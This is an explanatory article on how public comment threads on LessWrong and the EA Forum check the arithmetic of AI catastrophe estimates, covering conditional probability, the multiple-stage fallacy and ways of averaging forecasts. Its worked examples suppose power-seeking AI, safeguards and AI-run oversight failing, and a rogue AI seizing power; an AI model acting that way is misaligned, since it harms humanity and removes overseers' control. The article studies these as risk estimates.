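# How informal comment threads catch quantitative errors in AI risk arguments

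## How AI risk estimates are made and who checks them

An AI risk estimate is an estimate of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Published figures range from a fraction of a percent to more than half, depending partly on who is asked and what counts as a catastrophe. Few have appeared in scientific journals. Most are published in reports, blog posts or preprints (papers released without waiting for a journal), and the first people to check the arithmetic are often strangers in the comments.

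Those public replies, and any longer posts other people write in response, make up a comment thread. Judging whether a thread has caught a real mistake requires a few ideas from probability and some knowledge of how the estimates are made.

### Probability in one small example

An imaginary mountain clinic draws its electricity from the grid and keeps a diesel generator in reserve. Out of every 100 winters, the grid fails in 20 and the generator fails in 20. The clinic loses power only when both fail at once. The probability of a grid failure in a given winter is 20%. The odds are the probability that the grid fails divided by the probability that it doesn't, which is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

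It is tempting to multiply 20% by 20% and announce a 4% chance of a dark clinic. The sum is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that learning of one does not change the probability of the other. Here it does. The cold that brings down power lines also thickens diesel fuel, and in 10 of the 20 winters when the grid fails, the generator fails as well. The conditional probability of a generator failure, given a grid failure, is therefore 50%. With a vertical bar standing for "given", the rule is:

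P(both fail) = P(grid fails) × P(generator fails | grid fails) = 20% × 50% = 10%

The hasty answer was too low by a factor of 2.5, although both 20% figures used to calculate it were right.

A manager who knew nothing about the wiring could start from a base rate instead, which is how often something happens in a relevant comparison group, before considering the details of the case. Suppose 3 in 100 clinics nationwide lose all power in a typical winter, but 8 in 100 mountain clinics do. Both figures are accurate, but the manager still has to decide which group to compare the clinic with.

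Suppose two engineers inspect the building, and one puts the chance of a dark winter at 20% and the other at 1%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is their sum divided by two, or 10.5%. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert the probabilities to odds of 1/4 and 1/99, multiply them to get 1/396, and take the square root (because there are two engineers), which is about 1/20. Odds of 1 to 20 correspond to a probability of about 4.8%. The second method gives more weight to the engineer who is nearly certain. Forecasters disagree about which method to prefer. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean ("averaging log odds" is another name for taking the geometric mean of odds).

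### Three ways to build an estimate

Some authors estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by splitting it into stages and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises, each conditional on the ones before. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four layers of protection: science hits a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

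Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objected to the last of those four numbers. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, so if the systems have harmful goals, many of the oversight methods would fail just when they are needed. Grossi therefore raised the chance that the final layer fails from 50% to 75%, which brought the total to 9.375%.

A second approach is to ask many people and pool their answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median (the middle answer) was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave high answers. The organisers of the event, held at Harvard, asked their audience a slightly altered version of the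 question beforehand and got a mean of 50.5%. They thought self-selection was one likely reason for the gap, along with the changed wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Researchers have also put the survey question to language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10.0% across 241 models.

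People can also drop the conditions attached to a pooled figure when they repeat it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Catastrophe" there means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which falls short of extinction. That 10% and the language models' 10% are answers to different questions.

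The remaining approach projects a trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a version simple enough to calculate by hand. It estimates when AI will write code so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. One author assumed that AI assistance currently gives a 2-times speed-up, that the target is 20 times, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

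When inputs are uncertain, forecasters use simulations. The computer draws a value for each input from a plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Forecasters then report the median result as their headline estimate. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this method. Its model has eight parameters, whose ranges the author calls "basically educated guesses". The program draws the inputs independently, which is the same kind of assumption that went wrong at the clinic.

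A projection of this kind gives only a date. It becomes part of a risk argument when someone adds that safety work will not be ready by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made this argument in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 and warned that companies were not on track to make such a system safe.

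### Where estimates appear and how a thread works

Research organisations publish estimates on their own websites or on Substack, a newsletter platform where readers can comment. Academics tend to use arXiv, a preprint server whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. arXiv has no comment section, so people discuss preprints elsewhere, much of the time on two forums. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is devoted to better reasoning and has a lot of writing on AI. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

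Speed is one attraction of publishing this way. Lifland and colleagues said they had hurried to publish their November forecast and that it might contain modelling errors. They added, "We would love to be corrected on any mistakes we made."

Anyone with an account can post, comment and vote on the EA Forum. A moderator checks each newcomer's first post, but only for spam. After that, an author's posts can reach the front page without review. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score, called karma, affects how prominently a post appears. Votes from users with more karma count for more. Readers can also vote on whether they agree with a comment, which affects neither karma nor visibility. Under the forum's voting advice, users should not cast a strong downvote merely because they disagree. LessWrong, where the two-vote system began, works in much the same way.

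Neither karma nor agreement scores measure whether a calculation is right. Readers give a comment karma when they want others to see it and agreement votes when they share its view, perhaps without opening the spreadsheet. Early comments collect votes while a post is still attracting readers, so a careful correction posted three weeks later may appear far down the page. The EA Forum (2026) announced in July that it would try labelling AI-written posts automatically, using the score from a detection program. The label gives some evidence of who wrote a post, but doesn't show whether its calculations are correct.

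Authors can edit a post after publication, so they can fix an error within minutes of a reader spotting it. If they don't disclose the edit, the comment that pointed out the error seems to refer to a sentence that was never in the post. On LessWrong, authors with enough karma can moderate the replies to their own posts, though a public log records deletions and bans.

A user can cross-post the same text to both forums. Edits to the original carry over to the copy, but comments do not. Each copy has its own comment thread with a link to the other, so a reader who checks only one may miss the decisive objection.

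### How formal review differs

All of this is informal review, in which self-selected readers check a text in public, with no editor and no power to block publication. In formal review, the reviewers are invited or appointed.

At a journal, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous, before publication. They can demand changes, and the editor can reject the paper if the authors refuse. Their reports often stay private. In a commissioned review, an organisation picks experts, sometimes pays them, and asks for written assessments of a report. It may publish these next to the report, but the reviewers cannot block publication. Prize judges read many entries and rank them against the competition's criteria. They don't have to list mistakes, and a winning entry may contain several. Some prizes are not meant to correct errors. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues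 (2025) planned to reward the best alternatives to *AI 2027*, their scenario, which draws partly on trend extrapolation.

A referee has agreed to read the whole paper, including the appendix, while commenters have no duty to read any of it. But a comment thread is open to anyone, including someone who knows the statistical method or is willing to run the code.

### Errors, disputed inputs and false conclusions

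Comment threads often confuse errors with other complaints that need different answers. An error is a step that does not follow, whatever one believes about AI. Grossi's commentary contains one, describing the move from 6.25% to 9.375% as "roughly a 33% increase". The increase is 50%, because the difference of 3.125 percentage points, though a third of the new figure, is half of the old one. Everyone should accept that correction, including people who think Grossi's argument is excellent. It slightly helps the argument, since the effect is larger than stated.

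A disputed input is a number or assumption on which informed people can differ without anyone having miscalculated. A good example comes from the AI Futures model, a simulation by Lifland and colleagues. It relies on the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. One input controls whether each successive doubling of that length gets easier or harder. METR pointed out that changing this input could move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The author suspected that nobody could pin the value down, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. Rechecking the multiplication will not settle that, but a commenter can usefully rerun the model with another value and report how much the prediction changes.

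In March 2025 Benjamin Todd projected AI abilities at the end of 2026 by assuming that existing trends would continue. Todd (2026) scored those projections a year and a half later in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that progress had been faster than projected. A forecaster can extend a trend correctly and still reach a false conclusion, because the trend may not continue. A faulty calculation can also produce a true conclusion. Risk estimates can seldom be tested as clearly as Todd's projections. If someone gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and it does not happen, the 5% may have been right, far too high, or even too low. For decades, then, the only way to check most risk estimates is to check their steps and inputs.

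### Three questions to ask of any review

A comment thread's detection rate is the share of a text's errors that it catches. If a spreadsheet contains five errors and a thread finds two, the rate is 40%. The rate is hard to measure for a real report because nobody knows the total number of errors. A thread that catches two errors may have missed eight others, and a thread that catches none may mean that the text was clean or that nobody checked it.

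Commenters can also introduce errors by raising false alarms, which are objections that call a correct step an error. For example, a commenter might read the clinic's calculation and insist that the generator fails in 20% of winters, so the 50% must be a mistake. The commenter has confused a conditional probability with an unconditional one, and an author who accepts the objection will replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the commenter had instead argued from better records that the conditional figure was 30%, the objection would have been a dispute about an input, not a false alarm.

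Uptake is whether a valid correction changes the original text, its headline number and later uses of it. An earlier post from the Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*, shows uneven uptake. The post originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader noticed that the institute had instead asked experts what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The 23% was therefore a predicted vote share, not a probability, since an expert almost certain that the share would be 23% and one barely confident of it would give the same answer. The institute reworded both the report and the post, but an automatically generated summary in the comments under the corrected post still says the experts gave very rapid progress "only a 23% chance".

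## Checking whether the stages may be multiplied

When someone estimates a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several stages, the multiplication itself is seldom wrong. The trouble is usually in the numbers that go into it. A reader can check them in five steps:

1. Write out the chain. Put each stage as a statement that will turn out true or false, with the author's probability beside it.
2. For each stage, ask whether the author assumed that all the earlier stages had already happened.
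3. Look for a common cause, meaning a fact about the world that would make several stages more likely at once.
4. Look for routes to the same outcome that bypass a stage.
5. Recompute the total with better numbers and see how far it moves.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six safeguards to fail, one after another, and advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.9 if control is hard and 0.3 if it is easy. A sensible analyst asked about any one safeguard would average the two and answer 0.6. Multiplying six of those answers gives 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%.

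To get the true figure, we calculate the two worlds separately and average the results:

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = ½ × 0.5314 + ½ × 0.0007 ≈ 26.6%

The analyst's total is too low by a factor of almost six, although 0.6 was a reasonable answer to each question on its own. The analyst forgot that every failure is a clue about which world we are in. Picture 100 cases, 50 hard and 50 easy. The first safeguard fails in 45 of the hard cases and 15 of the easy ones. Once it has failed, the probability of a hard world is therefore 45 out of 60, or 75%. The probability that the second safeguard fails is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which happens to be 0.75 as well. The later safeguards work the same way:

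| Safeguard | Probability of a hard world, given the failures so far | Probability that this safeguard fails | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.879 | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 0.893 | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.898 | 26.6% |

With the right conditional probabilities, plain multiplication gives exactly the right answer.

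Real estimates don't divide the possibilities into two labelled worlds, so a checker has to ask what else they would conclude about the world if they learned that the first three stages had happened, and whether that would change their estimate for the fourth. It could raise or lower it. For example, if an early failure frightened governments into acting, later safeguards might become less likely to fail, and multiplying the unconditional figures would make the total too high.

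### Six premises and a total of 5%

In 2021 Carlsmith posted a draft of his report on the EA Forum and asked for feedback. He wanted to know how likely it was that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In simplified form, his premises and probabilities were:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion (65%).
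2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. His commentary suggests he took the conditions attached to the premises seriously. For example, he thought the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" if premises 2 and 3 are true. He warned readers that it is hard to imagine the earlier premises coming true and that adding premises tends to lower the total. He also warned that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, so he called the product a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two.

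Rob Bensinger, a commenter, thought the total was far too low. An estimate of 5% means 95% confidence that there will be no such catastrophe, and Bensinger thought the world looked like it was heading for one. He argued that if the true answer to a question is yes, careful study should not end in 94% confidence that the answer is no, so he suspected a mistake in the method. His first guess was the multiple-stage fallacy, which means making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving the later ones probabilities that are too low.

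Bensinger acknowledged that it might be rude to reject a careful analysis without offering one of his own or going through the premises. His objection was also hard to use, because he inferred from the answer that there was an error somewhere but didn't name a premise whose conditional probability was too low. He had started from a very different view, putting the chance of catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists were as hard to understand as the models of 2020 and nothing had upended the world order by then.

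Another commenter described more precisely when multiplying the stages would be an error. When people are competently trying to achieve something, most of the uncertainty may be about how hard and how well they are trying, which affects every step. It would then be better to estimate that common cause directly. The six-safeguard example has the same problem. The commenter did not think this invalidated the report, though, because the argument for an AI takeover requires several different things to happen.

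A forecaster in the thread defended the method. He had used chains of up to four steps himself, and said that good forecasters often break questions down. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive event will lead to something dramatic, such as a border clash leading to war. Asking about each step in between usually brings the estimate down to a more sensible level.

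In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that staged arguments can mislead, but said that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many conditions it depends on. He pointed to an appendix where he had restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and to a footnote reporting that the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. He suspected that critics mostly disagreed with his probabilities, not his method.

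Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises in the appendix gives 4.55%, slightly less than the 5.1% from the six premises. These figures are inconsistent. Any future in which all six premises are true also makes the three true, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high. The gap is tiny, and Carlsmith described small differences as noise. But the appendix is not much of a test because, as he admitted, he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises when he wrote it.

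He also asked for scenarios that bypassed the premises, and doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, they would add about five points and bring the total to about 10%, well above the one or two points he had added for them. No commenter offered a breakdown that settled how large the addition should be.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no reason in the report, so there is no evidence that the thread caused the change. Another year of AI progress or the commissioned reviews of his report could also have caused it. He left the six probabilities unchanged, so they still multiply to 5%. A reader cannot tell which of them he would now raise, or whether he now gives more weight to other routes. He had told Bensinger that he might give the 0.1% to 40% range more prominence in the main text, but the range is still in a footnote.

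Readers sometimes get the premises wrong. In a later LessWrong exchange, a commenter mocked the 80% for premise 2, misreading it as the chance that anyone would even try to build AI that pursues goals. Another reader pointed out that it was the chance of strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system, and the commenter accepted the correction. They still disagreed about the right number, partly because the report gives little indication of what counts as a strong incentive. One participant suggested spending of $1 billion a year, while another had a much larger sum in mind. The reader who made the correction did think the overall estimate was too low, because an AI takeover could easily happen without strong incentives to build systems of that exact kind.

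### Ten stages and a total of 0.4%

The longest of these threads is about a forecast of when a technology will arrive. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation interested in the dangers of advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. By "transformative" AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities:

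| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
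| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that a chain this long was "almost fated to produce low odds". They considered whether they had missed parallel routes or used unconditional probabilities, and declared themselves "innocent of both sins". They had clearly made some effort to condition their estimates on the earlier stages. Their 46% for chips and power was much higher than they would have given otherwise. They also thought that a world on its way to transformative AGI would face a greater danger of war and engineered pandemics, so conditioning lowered some of their estimates.

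One commenter nevertheless found a stage where it had failed. The war figure relied heavily on the danger that China would invade Taiwan, which made all of the most advanced AI chips at the time. But that stage assumes the world has already expanded chip production massively, so losing Taiwan should matter much less. Sanders replied in the thread, calling this "a great criticism" and saying their odds might be too closely tied to where factories stood in 2023.

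Another commenter made a similar objection about depressions. The essay put the chance of one at about 10% over 20 years, close to the historical rate, and the commenter thought it would be much lower in a world where AI cheaply did almost everything. Sanders agreed that such a world would look very different, but pointed out that cheap AGI would only arrive at the end of the process, too late to help build the factories needed to create it. Earlier and weaker AI could help, and the authors said they had tried to allow for that. The reply is sound, because a probability should be conditional on the world as it would be when the event might happen, which here is mostly before the last stage is complete. But how much the weaker AI would reduce the risk of a depression is a matter of judgement.

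The commenter who raised Taiwan also noticed that the meaning of the conditions kept changing. The first five stages have a joint probability of about 1%. If they all happen by 2043, they will probably be complete only just before the deadline, which leaves very little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. Yet the last five numbers imply a 62% chance of derailment. Sanders explained that these numbers were for a world that would have reached transformative AGI if nothing had interfered. That makes sense, but the table in the essay describes each number as conditional on the prior steps, so a reader who followed the table would be estimating something else.

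None of this changes the total much. Even if war could not cause any delay, the total would rise only from 0.40% to 0.57%. Removing all five derailment stages raises it to 1.06%, just enough to contradict the claim in the title.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had a more basic objection. He thought many of the stages affected how hard AGI was to reach but weren't strictly necessary. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and very capable AI can work with worse robots. He compared the method to judging whether the sum of five quantities will be above average by requiring all five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and normally distributed, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32, but their sum will be above average half the time, because high values can make up for low ones.

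Sanders answered that the essay multiplied conditional probabilities, but Christiano correctly replied that this did not help. In Christiano's example, the conditional probabilities are all one half, and 1/32 is the correct chance that all five are high, but it answers the wrong question. It is less clear how badly this problem affects the essay. Sanders said the essay had considered a wide range of computing needs before settling on a single figure, and Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after finding that discussion. The other stages remained in the multiplication as separate requirements. When Sanders asked for his own probabilities, Christiano said several of the events were too unclear for him to give any.

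The objection that could change the estimate most was that the essay has five stages for events that could delay AGI but none for events that could speed it up. The commenter who had raised Taiwan suggested three: an international race, a huge investment boom, and an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. Suppose each has a 5% chance of putting an off-track world back on track. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Adding the worlds that never went off track gives a total of about 14.2% (14.5% without intermediate rounding). Even with a 1% chance for each event, the total is about 3.3%, eight times the original figure.

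The commenter admitted that 5% could be much too high, because a race or a boom may not be enough for a world to meet the deadline if it would otherwise miss it by decades. Still, Sanders conceded that the essay had not explicitly included any probability for such events, and that doing so would be "very reasonable" and would produce much higher numbers. The essay had claimed that missing routes were not a problem, but it had missed this kind of route. The post still gives 0.4% and still includes the authors' denial that they made this mistake.

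Many of the other comments questioned individual inputs. Some readers thought 16% for running costs was far too low, since AI was already writing text for much less than $25 an hour. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower the essay's estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to that stage. Raising the stage to between 26% and 36% would bring the total to between 0.65% and 0.90%.

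Another reader questioned whether the forecast's target suits concerns about existential threats, since expensive AGI without robots might be dangerous enough. Dropping the stages for running costs and robots raises the total to about 4%, and dropping chips and power as well raises it to 9%. This doesn't show a mistake in the forecast of cheap, general automation, but it does mean that someone estimating the risk from AI should not simply use the 0.4%.

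One commenter also objected, mistakenly, that the probabilities could not be multiplied because they were not independent. Independence is required for multiplying unconditional probabilities, but the essay claimed to be using conditional ones, which can be multiplied however closely the stages are linked.

### Where the label came from

The phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" appears often in these threads. It comes from a Facebook post that Yudkowsky wrote in early 2016 about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had given Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

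Yudkowsky said that three things usually go wrong:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even when they know better, they don't change their minds enough when they merely imagine the earlier stages coming true.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage or the final outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

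The Trump case is good evidence of the problem with conditioning. Someone who had watched Trump win for months had learned something about his support that should have raised their probabilities for the later stages. The case is weaker evidence that the original 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy.

Yudkowsky's other example was weaker. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky called his calculation a "ridiculous and egregious" case. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional, and that he suspected Yudkowsky had missed the footnote saying so. He had left out other routes because he thought them very unlikely. He put physical revival, for example,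 below 0.1%. He accepted that his first version had too many separate "other" categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had since fixed that.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post thought that some of the criticism still applied. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. Stating in a footnote that the numbers are conditional does not show that the author considered this. Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine being in such a world properly, and said this was a reason to take these predictions less seriously.

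He disagreed that the method was a fallacy. Businesses use it routinely to predict how many people will complete each step of a process such as a purchase, and he said it works much better there than guessing the total. He asked for more examples of success and failure before anyone decided. Years later, someone writing about the subject on LessWrong still had not seen good evidence that the method gives systematically low answers. The case against it is based mainly on probability theory and a few memorable examples.

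Some readers have since complained about the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistake of treating the multiplication itself as invalid. Multiplying works for any number of stages, as it did for the clinic, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier stages. One of these readers accepted Yudkowsky's specific points but thought people too often used the name "multiple stage fallacy" without finding the actual mistake.

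The problem with middling probabilities is real, though. Suppose the true chance of some outcome is 90%, and someone splits it into 24 stages. Giving each stage 95% sounds generous, but the product is only 29%. To get back to 90%, the stages would need to average about 99.6%, a probability most people would hesitate to assign to even one stage.

That example comes from a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, where one character uses it against the other's pessimistic argument that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than humans, and that people cannot expect to handle all of them on the first try. If good methods tend to work across many of the changes, the chances of handling each one are linked, and multiplying them as if they were independent again makes survival look less likely than it is. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a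 simpler version. Someone who has no idea what 2093 will be like might put the chance of surviving superintelligence that year at 99%. Doing the same for each of 100 years and multiplying the results gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

One forum commenter criticized multi-stage models using a multi-stage calculation. The commenter supposed that a skilled forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first number, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth. The product is 8%, so the commenter concluded that the model is almost certainly wrong. But the commenter did not justify these percentages, and someone who underestimates one stage because they misjudge the world will probably underestimate the next for the same reason. An overestimate at one stage can also cancel out an underestimate at another.

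### The opposite mistake

The same faults can make a risk look too high when the argument is that any one of several routes would be enough. If the routes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up, so someone who gives each of ten routes 8% when the true figure is 2% will get 80% instead of 20%. If the routes can overlap, adding their probabilities counts some futures twice. The forecaster in the 2021 thread warned about the informal version of this mistake, which is to conclude that an outcome is very likely because several routes to it each seem "not-too-improbable".

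A common cause has the opposite effect when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. If the six safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. With the common cause, the chance is the average of 0.1⁶ and 0.7⁶, or 5.9%. Assuming independence makes safety look about 14 times less likely than it is. So when an author says that the case for a risk does not depend on any one scenario, the reader still has to check whether the scenarios share a cause.

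### Five stages and a total of 2.6%

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to settle whether someone has conditioned properly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and gave his own estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. He saw five ways in which things could turn out well:

1. Nobody ever builds artificial superintelligence (10%).
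2. Ordinary training makes it safe enough (70%).
3. If not, more sophisticated methods do (70%).
4. If those fail too, a near miss leads people to shut it down (60%).
5. If they don't shut it down, the AI is unable to defeat humanity anyway (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, writing that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He argued that Trump's early victories made the later ones very likely, whereas even misaligned AI would not make everyone's death close to certain.

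Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three of Yudkowsky's faults. Harms's best evidence was a sentence in which Bentham's Bulldog took "the outside view on each step", relying on a general sense of how uncertain such steps are. That is hard to do while imagining a specific world in which several protections have already failed. The two 70% figures are the obvious ones to check, because if ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment may be harder than we thought, and the more sophisticated methods may be less likely to work.

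If the chance that sophisticated methods succeed drops from 70% to 40%, the total risk doubles to 5.2%. If the chance of a shutdown also drops, from 60% to 40%, the total reaches 7.8%. The 40% figures are only illustrations. Bentham's Bulldog could keep his 70% by replying that failed training would make researchers try harder.

Harms also listed routes that he thought the five stages left out. A single rogue AI might seize power even if most others were safe, humans might gradually lose control through competition, or people might misuse an AI that does what they tell it. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse separately and put it at 8%. If that doesn't overlap with the 2.6%, the combined risk is about 10.6%, four times the figure that readers are likely to remember. Leaving out misuse would be an error in an estimate of the total risk from AI, though not in an estimate of the risk from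 misalignment.

The exchange did produce some corrections. Harms checked his paraphrase of the stages with Bentham's Bulldog before criticising them, and Bentham's Bulldog updated the review after acknowledging some of its problems. Harms had read stage 2 as referring only to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. When a reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current alignment methods in general, Harms added a note that, if so, much of his section on that stage might "fall flat".

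### Which objections found errors

The objection about Taiwan identified an error, not just a disputed input, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain already included the massive expansion in chip production. The complaint that they allowed for surprises that slow AI down but not for ones that speed it up also identified an error. Their table misdescribed what the derailment numbers were conditional on. Christiano's objection identifies an error wherever a strong result at one stage could make up for a weak one at another, although nobody in the thread worked out how much this affected the 0.4% estimate.

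Bensinger disputed Carlsmith's inputs and his conclusion. The 5% may have been much too low, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate, but no one in the thread found a faulty step. The disagreements over running costs, learning speed and Bentham's Bulldog's second 70% were also about inputs. Harms gave a good reason to distrust how Bentham's Bulldog chose his numbers, but we can't work out from it what they should have been.

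People can also find an error and still disagree widely about its size. The effect of allowing for events that speed up AI depends heavily on how likely each one is to change the outcome, and the commenters had no data to estimate that.

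## Checking how different people's answers were averaged

The authors in the last section chose their own probabilities. When an author collects probabilities from other people instead, commenters can also check how those answers were combined into one number. This calculation can change the result a lot. In a 2022 EA Forum thread, the author and commenters started from the same 42 people's answers and arrived at an AI risk of 1.6%, 2.3%, 9.65%, 17.3% and 18.7%.

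### Forty-two people and 5,000 synthetic estimates

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, published *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on the EA Forum. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation that put the risk from an out-of-control AI at 15% if AGI is ever invented. The foundation offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind and would have treated a figure below 3% as a major change.

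Bates surveyed people in online communities interested in AI risk, and 42 of them replied. Six of the questions came largely from Carlsmith's premises. The contest assumed that AGI would exist, so Bates dropped the premise about whether it becomes possible and added one about whether a human gave the fatal order. Each question assumed a yes to the ones before:

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
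| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is at first much harder to build than unsafe AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
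| Product of the six | 18.7% |

Bates thought the 18.7% was misleading because it ignored how much the respondents disagreed. The essay accounts for this disagreement by using 5,000 "synthetic" estimates. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to the first question, then one respondent's answer to the second (usually a different person's), and so on, and multiplied the six answers together. With 42 respondents there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations, so almost none of the 5,000 matched any one respondent's actual answers.

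Just over half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates took the geometric mean of their odds and got the headline figure of 1.6%.

Many of the estimates are low because the answers are multiplied together, so high answers can't offset a single very low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100%, the highest possible, leaves the product unchanged.

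Bates also tested the method on data with almost no disagreement, by moving each of Carlsmith's own probabilities up or down by no more than 1%. The simulation returned almost exactly Carlsmith's total. This sensible check shows that a spreadsheet bug did not cause the low figure, but it cannot show whether the geometric mean was the right way to summarise the results, because every kind of average gives nearly the same answer when the estimates are nearly the same.

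### A method borrowed from the search for aliens

The idea of mixing published estimates came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that we see no sign of aliens even though there ought to be many. Astronomers had estimated the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord pointed out that some of those factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The average number of civilisations can therefore be huge even when there is a good chance that we are the only one.

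The blogger Scott Alexander explained this with a coin. Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it came up heads and none if it came up tails. The average number of civilisations is 5 billion, but an empty sky should not surprise anybody, because it just means the coin landed tails.

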